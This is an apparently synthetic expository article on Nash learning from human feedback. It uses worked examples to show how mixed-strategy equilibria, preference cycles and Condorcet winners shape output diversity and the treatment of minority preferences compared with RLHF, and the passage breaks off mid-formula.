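# Mixed-strategy equilibria as language model policies: what they mean for output diversity and minority preferences

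## What it means for a language model to play a mixed strategy

A large language model responds to a prompt one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and a sampler picks one, until the response is complete. Developers first train the model to imitate a large body of writing. Then they train it on the judgements of human raters, who compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts these judgements into a score for each response and adjusts the model until it produces high-scoring ones.

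A newer family of methods does not use the score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model until raters prefer its responses to those of any rival model at least half the time. The paper treats this as a two-player game and aims for its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Some games have no such equilibrium unless the players randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, anyone who always plays rock loses to paper. A pure strategy always makes the same move, while a mixed strategy gives positive probability to at least two moves. A language model's moves are complete responses, so under a mixed strategy the same prompt may get two different answers if sent twice, and training aims for particular odds between them.

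Advocates of Nash training, meaning any method with this target, have claimed two benefits. Munos and colleagues argued that the equilibrium can fit the diversity of human preferences better than the highest-scoring response does. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) went further in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, arguing that it can preserve minority preferences where RLHF tends to collapse onto one response. Both claims depend on what the mixture is and where it comes from.

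### The preference game

Suppose a user asks a language model, "What should I cook tonight?", and the model has only three possible responses, which are recipes for a lentil curry, a mushroom risotto and a pizza. Suppose also that 35% of raters rank the curry first, the risotto second and the pizza last. Another 40% rank the risotto first, the pizza second and the curry last. The remaining 25% rank the pizza first, the curry second and the risotto last.

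A preference model is a function P(y ≻ y′ | x) that gives the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to response y′ for the prompt x. In practice it is a neural network that developers fit to raters' comparisons, but in this example we can find the probabilities by counting raters. The 35% group and the 25% group both prefer curry to risotto, so the probability for that pair is 60%, and the other pairs work the same way.

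| Share of raters who prefer the row to the column | Curry | Risotto | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Risotto | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Pizza | 65% | 25% | 50% |

A majority of raters prefers curry to risotto, a majority prefers risotto to pizza, and a majority prefers pizza to curry, which makes a preference cycle. Each rater's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. None of the three dishes is a Condorcet winner, which is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. The Smith set is the smallest set of responses such that a majority prefers each member to every response outside the set. Here it contains all three dishes. If the model could also suggest plain rice, and a majority preferred each of the three dishes to rice, the rice would fall outside the Smith set.

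A policy, written π(y | x), is the probability distribution over complete responses that a model gives for a prompt. To get the win rate of one policy against another, draw a response from each, look up the preference between the two, and average over all the draws:

P(π ≻ π′ | x) = Σ π(y | x) · π′(y′ | x) · P(y ≻ y′ | x), summed over all pairs y, y′.

A policy that suggests curry half the time and risotto half the time wins against one that always suggests pizza at a rate of ½ × 35% + ½ × 75%, or 55%. The training target of Munos and colleagues is then

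π* = arg max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

A candidate policy's worst case is its result against the rival it performs worst against. The chosen policy is the one whose worst case is least bad.

The game is constant-sum, because every comparison has one winner and the two players' win rates therefore add up to 1. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same set of policies and swapping their policies swaps their payoffs. For games like this one, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The theorem requires a payoff that is linear in each player's probabilities, which the formula above satisfies, and every blend of two strategies must also be a strategy. In its simplest form, it also requires a finite set of responses. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) assumes the set is finite, which is true of any real model with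 a limit on the length of its output.

Under those conditions, there is a win rate v that the first player can guarantee and the second player can stop the first from exceeding. By symmetry, the second player can also guarantee v. The two win rates add up to 1, so v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

Mixing is needed because the argument requires a blend of two strategies to be a strategy too. Pure strategies don't meet this requirement, since suggesting curry half the time and risotto half the time is not a pure strategy. A model that always suggests curry can fall to 35%, against a rival that always suggests pizza. One that always suggests risotto can fall to 40%, and one that always suggests pizza can fall to 25%. The best guarantee without randomizing is therefore 40%, while the theorem shows that randomizing can guarantee 50%.

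The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting idea of alignment as non-domination, in which the aligned policy is one that no competitor systematically beats. This is a weaker requirement than giving the best answer, and when preferences form a cycle, it is hard to say what "best" would mean.

### Why no response in the mixture is best

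For the dinner prompt, the equilibrium is curry with probability 50%, risotto with 30% and pizza with 20%. For three responses in a cycle, a short formula gives these weights from the majority margins. Against this policy, a rival that always suggests curry wins 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 50% of the time. A rival that always suggests risotto wins 20% + 15% + 15% = 50%, and one that always suggests pizza wins 32.5% + 7.5% + 10% = 50%. Any other rival is a mixture of these three, so it also wins half the time.

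The three numbers agree because of a general property of equilibria. At an equilibrium, no response can win more than half the time against the policy, or a rival could beat the policy by always using that response. Liu and colleagues prove from the constant-sum property that the policy also wins exactly half the time against itself. This win rate is the average of the win rates of the responses in the policy's support, meaning those it gives positive probability. Since the average is one half and none of those win rates exceeds one half, every response in the support must win exactly half the time against the policy. Every response outside the support wins at most half the time. Game theorists call this the indifference property.

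The probabilities are chosen so that no rival can beat the mixture on average, so they don't measure quality. In the example, the curry gets the largest share even though the risotto is the favourite of the largest group and has the highest average win rate against the other two dishes (57.5%, compared with 47.5% for the curry).

Testing a trained model against the equilibrium policy can miss a collapse in its output. Suppose that training goes wrong and the model always suggests curry. It still wins 50% of comparisons against the equilibrium policy, the same as before. The collapse shows up only against an opponent that exploits it, here one that always suggests pizza and wins 65%. A better measure is the duality gap, which Cai and colleagues use for this purpose. It is the highest win rate any rival can reach against the policy, minus the lowest win rate the policy gets against any rival.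 At an equilibrium the gap is zero. For the model that always suggests curry, it is 65 − 35, or 30 percentage points.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model does not pick a whole recipe in one go. It produces a chain of tokens, each with a probability that depends on the prompt and on all the tokens so far, and the probability of the complete response is the product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

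A language model chooses each token based on all the preceding text, so sampling token by token gives the same distribution as a single random choice among complete responses. A model that samples this way is therefore already playing a mixed strategy over responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes language model training either as a sequence of decisions, one per token, or as a single choice among responses to a given prompt. Munos and colleagues take the second view, and "mixed" refers to the choice among complete responses.

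The network produces the same table of probabilities each time it is given the same prompt, apart from small numerical noise in the hardware. The randomness comes from the sampler, which uses a random number generator to draw from that table. Whether a language model can randomize when asked to is a separate question. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) tested this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. The model correctly stated that each side should show heads half the time, but its moves did not follow that rule, even when it was explicitly told to play the equilibrium. Nash training does not require this skill, because it works directly on the probabilities and the model need not produce any text about randomizing.

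Each prompt is a separate game. "What is the capital of France?" presumably has one response that nearly every rater prefers, so a pure strategy suits it. Adding "I have no oven" to "What should I cook tonight?" makes a different prompt with its own preference table, in which the pizza will do badly. In theory, the policy's probabilities for each prompt can be set independently, so maximizing the average over prompts means solving each game separately. The theorems ignore the fact that a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change made for one will affect others.

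One can also compute the mixture explicitly when answering. The Best-of-Nash algorithm in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws N candidate responses from an existing model, uses a preference model to compare them in pairs, and solves the resulting N-by-N game by linear programming. Best-of-N sampling, a common alternative, keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, whereas Best-of-Nash computes a probability distribution over the candidates and draws the final answer from it. This distribution is the mixed strategy, written out as a short list of numbers. In a trained model, the mixed strategy is spread through billions of parameters, and one can only estimate it by sampling.

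### What decoding does to the mixture

Developers seldom sample from the model's unmodified probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which makes any policy pure, whatever probabilities the model learned in training. Temperature is a milder adjustment. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. If the first token of the response determines the dish, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

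For a mixture at equilibrium this does harm that one can calculate.

| Decoding of the equilibrium policy | Curry | Risotto | Pizza | Best win rate of any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 54% (always pizza) |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 65% (always pizza) |

A user who lowers the temperature to get "safer" answers moves the model off the equilibrium and loses its guarantee. The loss is small here at a temperature of 0.5, but greedy decoding does worse than always answering with the risotto, which no rival beats more than 60% of the time.

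The effect also depends on wording, which has nothing to do with raters' tastes. Suppose the curry's 50% is split evenly between two openings, "Lentil curry" and "Curry with lentils". The first-token probabilities are now 0.25 and 0.25 for the curry, 0.3 for the risotto and 0.2 for the pizza. Greedy decoding picks the risotto, even though the curry is still by far the most likely dish. A temperature of 0.5 gives the curry 49%, the risotto 35% and the pizza 16%, quite different from the row in the table. Two models with identical odds over dishes at temperature 1 can therefore have different odds at other temperatures. A claim that a model plays a certain mixture applies only to that model with particular sampler settings.

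### Why reward maximization gives one answer

Standard RLHF begins by fitting a score r(y) to each response. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Scores rank the responses in a single order, so they cannot represent a preference cycle. If raters compare each pair of dishes equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.20 for the risotto, −0.07 for the curry and −0.13 for the pizza. These scores imply that 57% of raters prefer the risotto to the curry, but only 40% do. The scores also depend on which comparisons the raters made, as Munos and colleagues point out. If most of the comparisons were between the curry and the risotto, the curry would score higher than the risotto. Given enough data, a preference model converges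 on the same table of pairwise preferences whichever pairs were compared most often.

The second step is to train the policy for the highest expected score, Σ π(y | x) · r(y). This is a weighted average of the scores, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest one. Always suggesting risotto scores 0.20, while the 50-30-20 mixture scores roughly zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the optimal policy is deterministic when one response has the top score, and puts probability only on the tied responses when several share it. Even a response that leads by a thousandth of a point gets all the probability. This would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective penalizes any probability on the second-best response. Korbak and colleagues connect this with the loss of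 fluency and variety that earlier work had observed in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks. Researchers often call such narrowing mode collapse, meaning that a model's output concentrates on a few responses or styles although others would be acceptable.

Using a preference model makes mixing necessary only when the opponent can adapt to the policy, as it can in the Nash game. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate is also a weighted average over responses, so some single response always maximizes it. Cai and colleagues describe IPO (identity preference optimization), which uses preferences directly but trains against an opponent that never changes. Without some further term in its objective, IPO would collapse just as reward maximization does.

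There is such a further term in almost all practical training. Developers keep a copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). With this penalty the optimum of reward maximization is no longer a single response. Korbak and colleagues give it in closed form:

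π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(y) / β).

If the reference model suggests the three dishes equally often, β = 1 gives about 40% risotto, 31% curry and 29% pizza. Lowering β to 0.1 gives 91%, 6% and 3%, and as β approaches zero, the policy approaches suggesting risotto every time. So an RLHF model in use need not be deterministic, and its remaining variety comes partly from the reference model. Nash training normally applies the same penalty to both players, which makes the equilibrium unique but also shifts it. Liu and colleagues contrast a reward maximizer that collapses with a Nash policy that mixes, but they do so in the limit where the penalty vanishes. They justify this by noting that the coefficient is typically small in practice. How much of the contrast remains at ordinary values of β has to be measured.

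### Three senses of diversity

People debating Nash training use "diversity" to mean at least three different things, and the dinner prompt is enough to distinguish them.

The term "mixed strategy" refers only to randomness across samples, meaning that the same prompt, sent again, can get a different response. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a solution as mixed if its support contains more than one response. A policy that suggests curry 98% of the time and each of two other dishes 1% of the time meets this definition, as does a policy that suggests only curry but in a thousand different wordings.

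Variety of content is how much the responses differ in substance, and it does not require randomness. A model that always gives the same paragraph suggesting curry, risotto and pizza plays a pure strategy, yet it covers all three dishes. A model that chooses at random among a thousand wordings of the curry recipe still suggests only one dish.

A mixed equilibrium need not serve each group of raters in proportion to its size. In the example, 40% of raters like the risotto best, but the equilibrium produces it 30% of the time. The curry is the favourite of 35% of raters and appears 50% of the time, while the pizza is the favourite of 25% and appears 20% of the time. The output is varied, but the largest group's favourite falls furthest below its share of raters. A policy meant to reproduce the raters' proportions would need a different target, which the literature calls preference matching.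 This usually requires the probability of each response to equal the probability implied by the raters' preferences.

Papers in this area often conflate how varied a model's output is with how closely it matches the population. Munos and colleagues based their case on an example with three types of people, and their point was about the match with the population. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) credits them with the claim that the equilibrium can yield "a more diverse distribution", which concerns the spread of the output. Liu and colleagues ask whether a Nash-trained model will "diversify its outputs, or, put differently, preserve minority preferences", but these are two different questions. Their theorem, about when the support has more than one response, addresses only the first. A minority benefits only if it likes the extra responses and they come up often enough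 for its members to see them.

How often a policy must produce a dish to satisfy the people who prefer it depends on how they use the model. A pizza lover who asks the equilibrium policy for one dinner idea gets something else four times out of five. Cai and Zheng study a different arrangement, in which the model draws several independent responses and the user picks a favourite. With five draws from the same policy, the chance of getting pizza at least once rises from 20% to about 67%. Randomness across samples helps people with different tastes in this arrangement, but Cai and Zheng object that Nash training often produces a policy with no randomness. If even a slim majority of raters had preferred the curry to the pizza, as well as to the risotto, the equilibrium policy would return curry every time, so drawing five responses would not help the pizza lover.

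## Three groups of raters whose preferences form a cycle

Munos and colleagues supported their claim about diversity with an invented example that has one prompt, three possible responses (y₁, y₂ and y₃) and three types of rater. The claim rests on this example because their summarization experiments measured only how often one model's summaries beat another's. Each type of rater has a firm preference in one pair of responses and is equally likely to choose either response in the other two pairs.

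| Type of rater | Firm preference | Share of raters | Share at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | y₂ over y₁ | 1/3 − ε | 23.3% |
| Type 2 | y₁ over y₃ | 1/3 + ε/2 | 38.3% |
| Type 3 | y₃ over y₂ | 1/3 + ε/2 | 38.3% |

The number ε controls how uneven the population is. The three types are equally common when ε is zero, and type 1 is rarer than the others when ε is positive.

The share of raters who prefer y₂ to y₁ is all of type 1 plus half of everyone else, or (1/3 − ε) + ½(2/3 + ε) = 2/3 − ε/2. The same calculation applies to the other pairs.

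| Share of raters who prefer the row to the column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 2/3 + ε/4 |
| y₂ | 2/3 − ε/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 − ε/4 |
| y₃ | 1/3 − ε/4 | 2/3 + ε/4 | 1/2 |

At ε = 0.1, 61.7% of raters prefer y₂ to y₁, 69.2% prefer y₁ to y₃, and 69.2% prefer y₃ to y₂. These preferences form a cycle, like the one among the three recipes.

### How the margins set the mixture

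The equilibrium for any cycle of three responses depends only on the three margins, the amounts by which each majority exceeds one half. Suppose A beats B by a margin a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. No single response can be the equilibrium, because each loses to another. A mixture of only two responses also fails, because one of the two beats the other, so the weaker one wins less than half the time against the mixture. All three must therefore be in the support, and by the indifference property each wins exactly half the time against the policy.

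For A, this means that what it gains against B has to cancel what it loses against C. The same goes for B, with C and A:

a · p(B) = c · p(C)

b · p(C) = a · p(A)

Together these give p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = b : c : a, so each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The condition for C then holds automatically. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) explains that this happens because each entry in a table of margins is the negative of its mirror image, and any such table with an odd number of rows has at least one redundant row. The paper also shows that in games drawn at random, an equilibrium practically never mixes an even number of actions.

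C's weight depends on the margin by which A beats B. If that margin is large, a rival can do well by playing A against any policy that includes B, so the policy needs more of C, which beats A. In the recipe example, curry beat risotto by 10 points, risotto beat pizza by 25 and pizza beat curry by 15. Each dish's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the policy suggests curry 50% of the time, risotto 30% and pizza 20%.

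In the example of Munos and colleagues, the margins are 1/6 − ε/2 for y₂ over y₁, and 1/6 + ε/4 for both y₁ over y₃ and y₃ over y₂. They add up to one half, so doubling each one gives the probabilities:

- y₁: 1/3 + ε/2
- y₂: 1/3 + ε/2
- y₃: 1/3 − ε

The paper gives this equilibrium for any ε between −1/3 and 1/3. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 38.3%, 38.3% and 23.3%. A rival that always gives y₁ then wins 19.2% + 14.7% + 16.1% = 50% of the time. One that always gives y₂ wins 23.6% + 19.2% + 7.2% = 50%, and one that always gives y₃ wins 11.8% + 26.5% + 11.7% = 50%.

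The equilibrium policy is a mixture only because the raters' preferences form a cycle. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) makes the same point about maximal lotteries. In voting theory, a maximal lottery is a distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin, and the equilibrium policy is the same object. When two voters out of three prefer one option to another, the less popular option gets probability zero. Adding a third option that completes a cycle raises that probability to 1/3. Similarly, if y₃ were not available to the language model, the equilibrium policy would always give y₂. With y₃ available, y₁ rises from 0% to 38.3% of the output at ε = 0.1, although no rater has changed their preference between y₁ and y₂.

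### What reward maximization does with the same raters

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates against the others. This is because the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Munos and colleagues prove a version of this for any sampling distribution, with the averages computed over the responses used to collect the data.

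| Response | Average win rate against the other two | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 + 3ε/8 | 53.75% |
| y₂ | 1/2 − 3ε/8 | 46.25% |
| y₃ | 1/2 | 50% |

Reward maximization without a KL penalty therefore always gives y₁ when ε is above zero and always gives y₂ when ε is below zero. At ε = 0.1 it gives y₁ even though 61.7% of raters prefer y₂ to y₁. If ε moves from 0.001 to −0.001, type 1's share of raters grows by 0.2 percentage points, but the policy switches completely from y₁ to y₂. The same change in ε shifts each probability in the equilibrium by at most 0.2 percentage points.

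Munos and colleagues based their diversity claim on the equilibrium, which mixes three responses almost evenly, "one being preferred by each category of humans". They also argued that the equilibrium is less sensitive to who the raters are, because it changes gradually as the mix of raters changes, while the reward-maximizing policy can change abruptly.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLHF as developers practise it, because the KL penalty smooths out the jump. Munos and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to 0.05 for the RLHF baseline in their summarization experiment. The middle column below shows the closed-form solution for that penalty if the reference model gives the three responses equally often.

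| ε | Reward maximization, no penalty (y₁ / y₂ / y₃) | Reward maximization, β = 0.05 | Nash equilibrium, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 / 100 / 0% | 2 / 87 / 12% | 28 / 28 / 43% |
| −0.01 | 0 / 100 / 0% | 27 / 40 / 33% | 33 / 33 / 34% |
| 0.01 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 40 / 27 / 33% | 34 / 34 / 32% |
| 0.1 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 87 / 2 / 12% | 38 / 38 / 23% |

When the groups are close to evenly split, the penalized RLHF policy is also a fairly even mixture, and it changes gradually. The contrast is still large at ε = 0.1, where y₂ nearly disappears under RLHF. Adding the penalty of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used for Nash training moves the equilibrium at ε = 0.1 by less than one percentage point.

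*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* raises a different objection, that a worst-case objective is pessimistic and may not be the right one for fine-tuning a model. In this example, pessimism lowers the win rate only slightly against an opponent that picks among the three responses at random. At ε = 0.1, always giving y₁ wins 52.5% of the time against that opponent, and the equilibrium wins 50%. But always giving y₁ wins only 38.3% of the time against an opponent that always gives y₂, while the equilibrium wins at least 50% against any opponent.

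### Whether the mixture matches the raters

When the three types of rater are equally common, each response gets a third of the output, which matches each type's share of the raters. This match is weak evidence because the example is symmetrical, so any rule that treats the responses alike would produce it. Uneven populations are a better test. The table below, for ε = 0.1, pairs each response with the type that favours it, as Munos and colleagues do.

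| Response | Raters who favour it | Their share of raters | Its share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | Type 2 (over y₃) | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| y₂ | Type 1 (over y₁) | 23.3% | 38.3% |
| y₃ | Type 3 (over y₂) | 38.3% | 23.3% |

The smallest group's favourite is tied for the largest share, and type 3, which is as large as type 2, sees its favourite least often. This mismatch between group size and output share can work against majorities and minorities alike. At ε = −1/3, the other end of the paper's range, type 1 makes up two thirds of the raters. Its favourite, y₂, gets one sixth of the output, and so does y₁, which it firmly ranks below y₂. The remaining two thirds goes to y₃.

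This follows from the rule for the weights, in which a response's weight comes from the margin between the other two responses. Only one type has a firm view on each pair, so the margin for that pair is half of that type's share. The probability of each response therefore equals the share of raters who have no firm view about it. For example, y₃ appears 23.3% of the time because 23.3% of raters are type 1, whose only firm view is about y₁ and y₂.

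A defender of the example could reply that these types don't have proper favourites. A type 1 rater prefers y₂ to y₁ but treats y₃ as level with both, which no consistent ranking allows. We can give every rater a full ranking, without changing the preference table, by assuming that half of type 1 puts y₃ first and half puts it last, and splitting the other types in the same way. At ε = 0.1, 38.3% of raters then rank the responses y₁, y₃, y₂ from best to worst, 30.8% rank them y₂, y₁, y₃, and 30.8% rank them y₃, y₂, y₁. Equal numbers of raters rank y₂ and y₃ first, but the equilibrium policy outputs y₂ 38.3% of the time and y₃ only 23.3%.

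So the same table can come from populations with different favourites. Kim and colleagues give another example of two populations with identical pairwise preferences. Each of three responses is the first choice of a third of the raters in one population, while the first choices in the other split two thirds, zero and one third. Any method that uses only the pairwise table, including Nash training and reward maximization, must give both populations the same policy, so it cannot match the group sizes in both. Matching group sizes is only one possible goal, but it is the natural reading of "aligned with the diversity" of a policy's raters.

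The mismatch can be much larger than in the example of Munos and colleagues. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe 900 voters and four options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 375 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 300 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 225 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |

Options 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle: 75% of the voters prefer option 1 to option 2, 66.7% prefer 2 to 3, and 58.3% prefer 3 to 1. Each of the three is preferred to option 4 by 75% of the voters. These margins give options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Option 4 never appears, although a quarter of the voters rank it first, whereas option 2 sometimes appears despite being nobody's first choice.

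### How far the smoothness extends

The argument about stability holds up better, because the equilibrium for a cycle like this one avoids both the collapse and the sudden switch. Each weight is a margin divided by the sum of the three margins, so the weights change gradually as long as the cycle persists and the sum is not close to zero. In the example of Munos and colleagues, the sum is always one half, so if type 1 shrinks by one percentage point, y₃'s share of the output falls by exactly one point. No response disappears while all three types exist, even with no KL penalty.

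Some cycles are much less stable. Kim and colleagues construct one from three groups of nearly equal size, each with its own favourite response and indifferent between the other two. The first group is larger than a third by a small amount δ, and the second is smaller by the same amount. If everyone answers honestly, y₁ narrowly beats both other responses and the equilibrium policy always gives it. If the third group falsely reports that it prefers y₂ to y₁, the preferences form a cycle in which y₂ beats y₁ by 1/6 − δ, while the other two margins are only δ/2. The equilibrium weights are then 3δ for y₁, 3δ for y₂ and 1 − 6δ for y₃.

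At δ = 1/12, the third group's favourite gets half the output, and at δ = 0.01 it gets 94%, up from zero in both cases. The group gains by exaggerating a preference between two responses it doesn't care about, because the margin between those two sets its favourite's weight. The result is also fragile. If δ falls from 0.01 to −0.01, y₂ beats both of the others and gets all of the output, although no entry in the preference table changes by more than two percentage points.

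The equilibrium can also jump when the margins are large, if the cycle breaks. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, study the same game, but with mixtures over whole language models, as a replacement for leaderboards. In their example, 80% of English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, 80% prefer model 2 to model 3, and 80% prefer model 1 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users split the same way on the first two pairs, but 80% of them prefer model 3 to model 1. Khalaf and colleagues use this example to show that the mixture is sensitive to how many users come from each group, and we can calculate how sensitive it is from the rule for the weights.

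| English-speaking share of users | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The mixture changes gradually up to 49%, but between 49% and 51% model 3 falls from about half of the output to none. At exactly 50%, models 1 and 3 tie, and the equilibria range from an even split between the two to model 1 every time. The jump is consistent with a result that Brandl and Brandt state, that the set of maximal lotteries changes continuously with voters' preferences, because the set includes both of these policies at the tie. A model trained on either side of the tie gets only one of them.

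Munos and colleagues do not encounter this jump, because the preferences of their three rater types form a cycle for every value of ε strictly between −1/3 and 1/3. The practical value of the stability argument therefore depends on how often raters' preferences form cycles.

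## When the equilibrium is mixed: Condorcet winners in theory and in data

Whether the equilibrium policy is a mixture depends on whether any response is a Condorcet winner. A preference cycle alone is not enough to make it a mixture. Liu and colleagues prove this in a paper that the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, and then estimate how often a Condorcet winner exists. The proof is solid, but the estimate depends heavily on the number of raters.

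### Pure with a Condorcet winner, mixed without one

Suppose no pair of responses splits the raters exactly in half. This always holds if the number of raters is odd and each ranks the responses without ties.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. If there is one, a policy that always gives it is an equilibrium, because no rival can beat that policy more than half the time. It is the only equilibrium because any other policy sometimes gives a different response. A rival that always gives the Condorcet winner wins more than half of those comparisons and half of the rest, so it beats the other policy more than half the time overall.

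Conversely, suppose that always giving some response y is an equilibrium. Then no other response beats y, because otherwise a rival could gain by always giving the response that does. Since there are no ties, y beats every other response, so it is a Condorcet winner.

Ties would make the result less clear-cut, because there can then be both pure and mixed equilibria, as there were when the numbers of English- and Spanish-speaking users were equal.

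Liu and colleagues use a table of four responses to show that a cycle is not enough.

| Share of raters who prefer the row to the column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| y₂ | 49% | 50% | 51% | 48% |
| y₃ | 54% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| y₄ | 53% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁. With only these three responses, the rule for cycles of three would give y₁ one sixth of the output, y₂ two thirds and y₃ one sixth. But y₄ narrowly beats all three, so adding it removes all the variety, and the equilibrium policy gives y₄ every time.

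If there is no Condorcet winner, however, there must be a cycle. From any response, we can move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Because the number of responses is finite, this path eventually returns to one it has already visited. A cycle of four or more responses contains a cycle of three, because comparing two responses that are not neighbours in the cycle gives a shorter cycle whichever wins. Anyone looking for cycles in data therefore only has to check groups of three.

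### Which responses the mixture contains

Without ties, a mixed equilibrium contains at least three responses, because a mixture of two fails for the same reason it did in a cycle of three.

The support also lies inside the Smith set. Suppose a policy sometimes gives responses from outside the set. If it gives only outside responses, any member of the set beats it. Otherwise, consider a rival that gives only members of the set, in the same relative proportions as the policy. The rival wins half the time against the policy's responses from the set, because they have the same distribution as its own, and more than half the time against the outside responses. It therefore beats the policy overall, so the policy is not an equilibrium.

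Membership of the Smith set does not guarantee any of the output, though. Liu and colleagues give a table of four responses that would result if three equal groups of raters ranked them as follows:

- y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄
- y₂, y₃, y₄, y₁
- y₄, y₃, y₁, y₂

Every pairwise majority is two to one. Since y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁, all four responses are in the Smith set. Yet the only equilibrium outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃ a third of the time each and never outputs y₄, even though a third of the raters rank y₄ first and nobody ranks y₃ first. Against this policy, y₄ wins 44% of the time, because it beats y₁ but loses to y₂ and y₃.

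### Four cases compared with reward maximization

Liu and colleagues divide possible preferences into four cases and compare what the two methods produce in each, assuming training runs to completion and the KL penalty is close to zero.

| Raters' preferences | Nash training | Reward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| The Bradley-Terry model holds | Always the Condorcet winner | Always the Condorcet winner |
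| No cycle, but the Bradley-Terry model fails | Always the Condorcet winner | Always the response with the highest fitted score |
| A cycle and a Condorcet winner | Always the Condorcet winner | Always the response with the highest fitted score |
| No Condorcet winner | A mixture of at least three responses | Always the response with the highest fitted score |

In the two middle cases, each method collapses to a single response, but the two responses can differ. In the paper's example, two raters out of five rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. The Condorcet winner is y₃, which beats each of the others by three votes to two, but y₁ has a higher average win rate, 70% against 60%, because all five raters prefer it to y₂. Reward maximization therefore always gives y₁, the minority's first choice, while Nash training always gives y₃.

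The disagreement also depends on how developers collect the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper, cites a result that RLHF does select the Condorcet winner if only one evaluator labels each pair. Every observed win rate is then 0% or 100%, so a response that wins all its comparisons must also have the highest average win rate.

Nash training produces more varied output than reward maximization only when there is no Condorcet winner, so the diversity claim depends on how often that happens.

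### The probability results

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so we can describe the population by the share of raters who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew these shares at random, with all combinations equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. With three responses, a cycle occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium is pure in the other 94%.

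This changes as the number of responses grows. The paper assumes that each rater independently draws a ranking from the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. The rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then keeps picking from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. If all the weights are equal, all rankings are equally likely, which voting theorists call impartial culture.

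With at least three raters and weights that stay within fixed limits, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses, n, increases. For example, with three equally weighted raters, 300 responses make 100 separate groups of three. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the rest, so the chance that none does is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. But a cycle among poor responses has no effect on the equilibrium.

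The diversity claim needs the paper's other result, which is about Condorcet winners. With m raters, the probability that one exists falls, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

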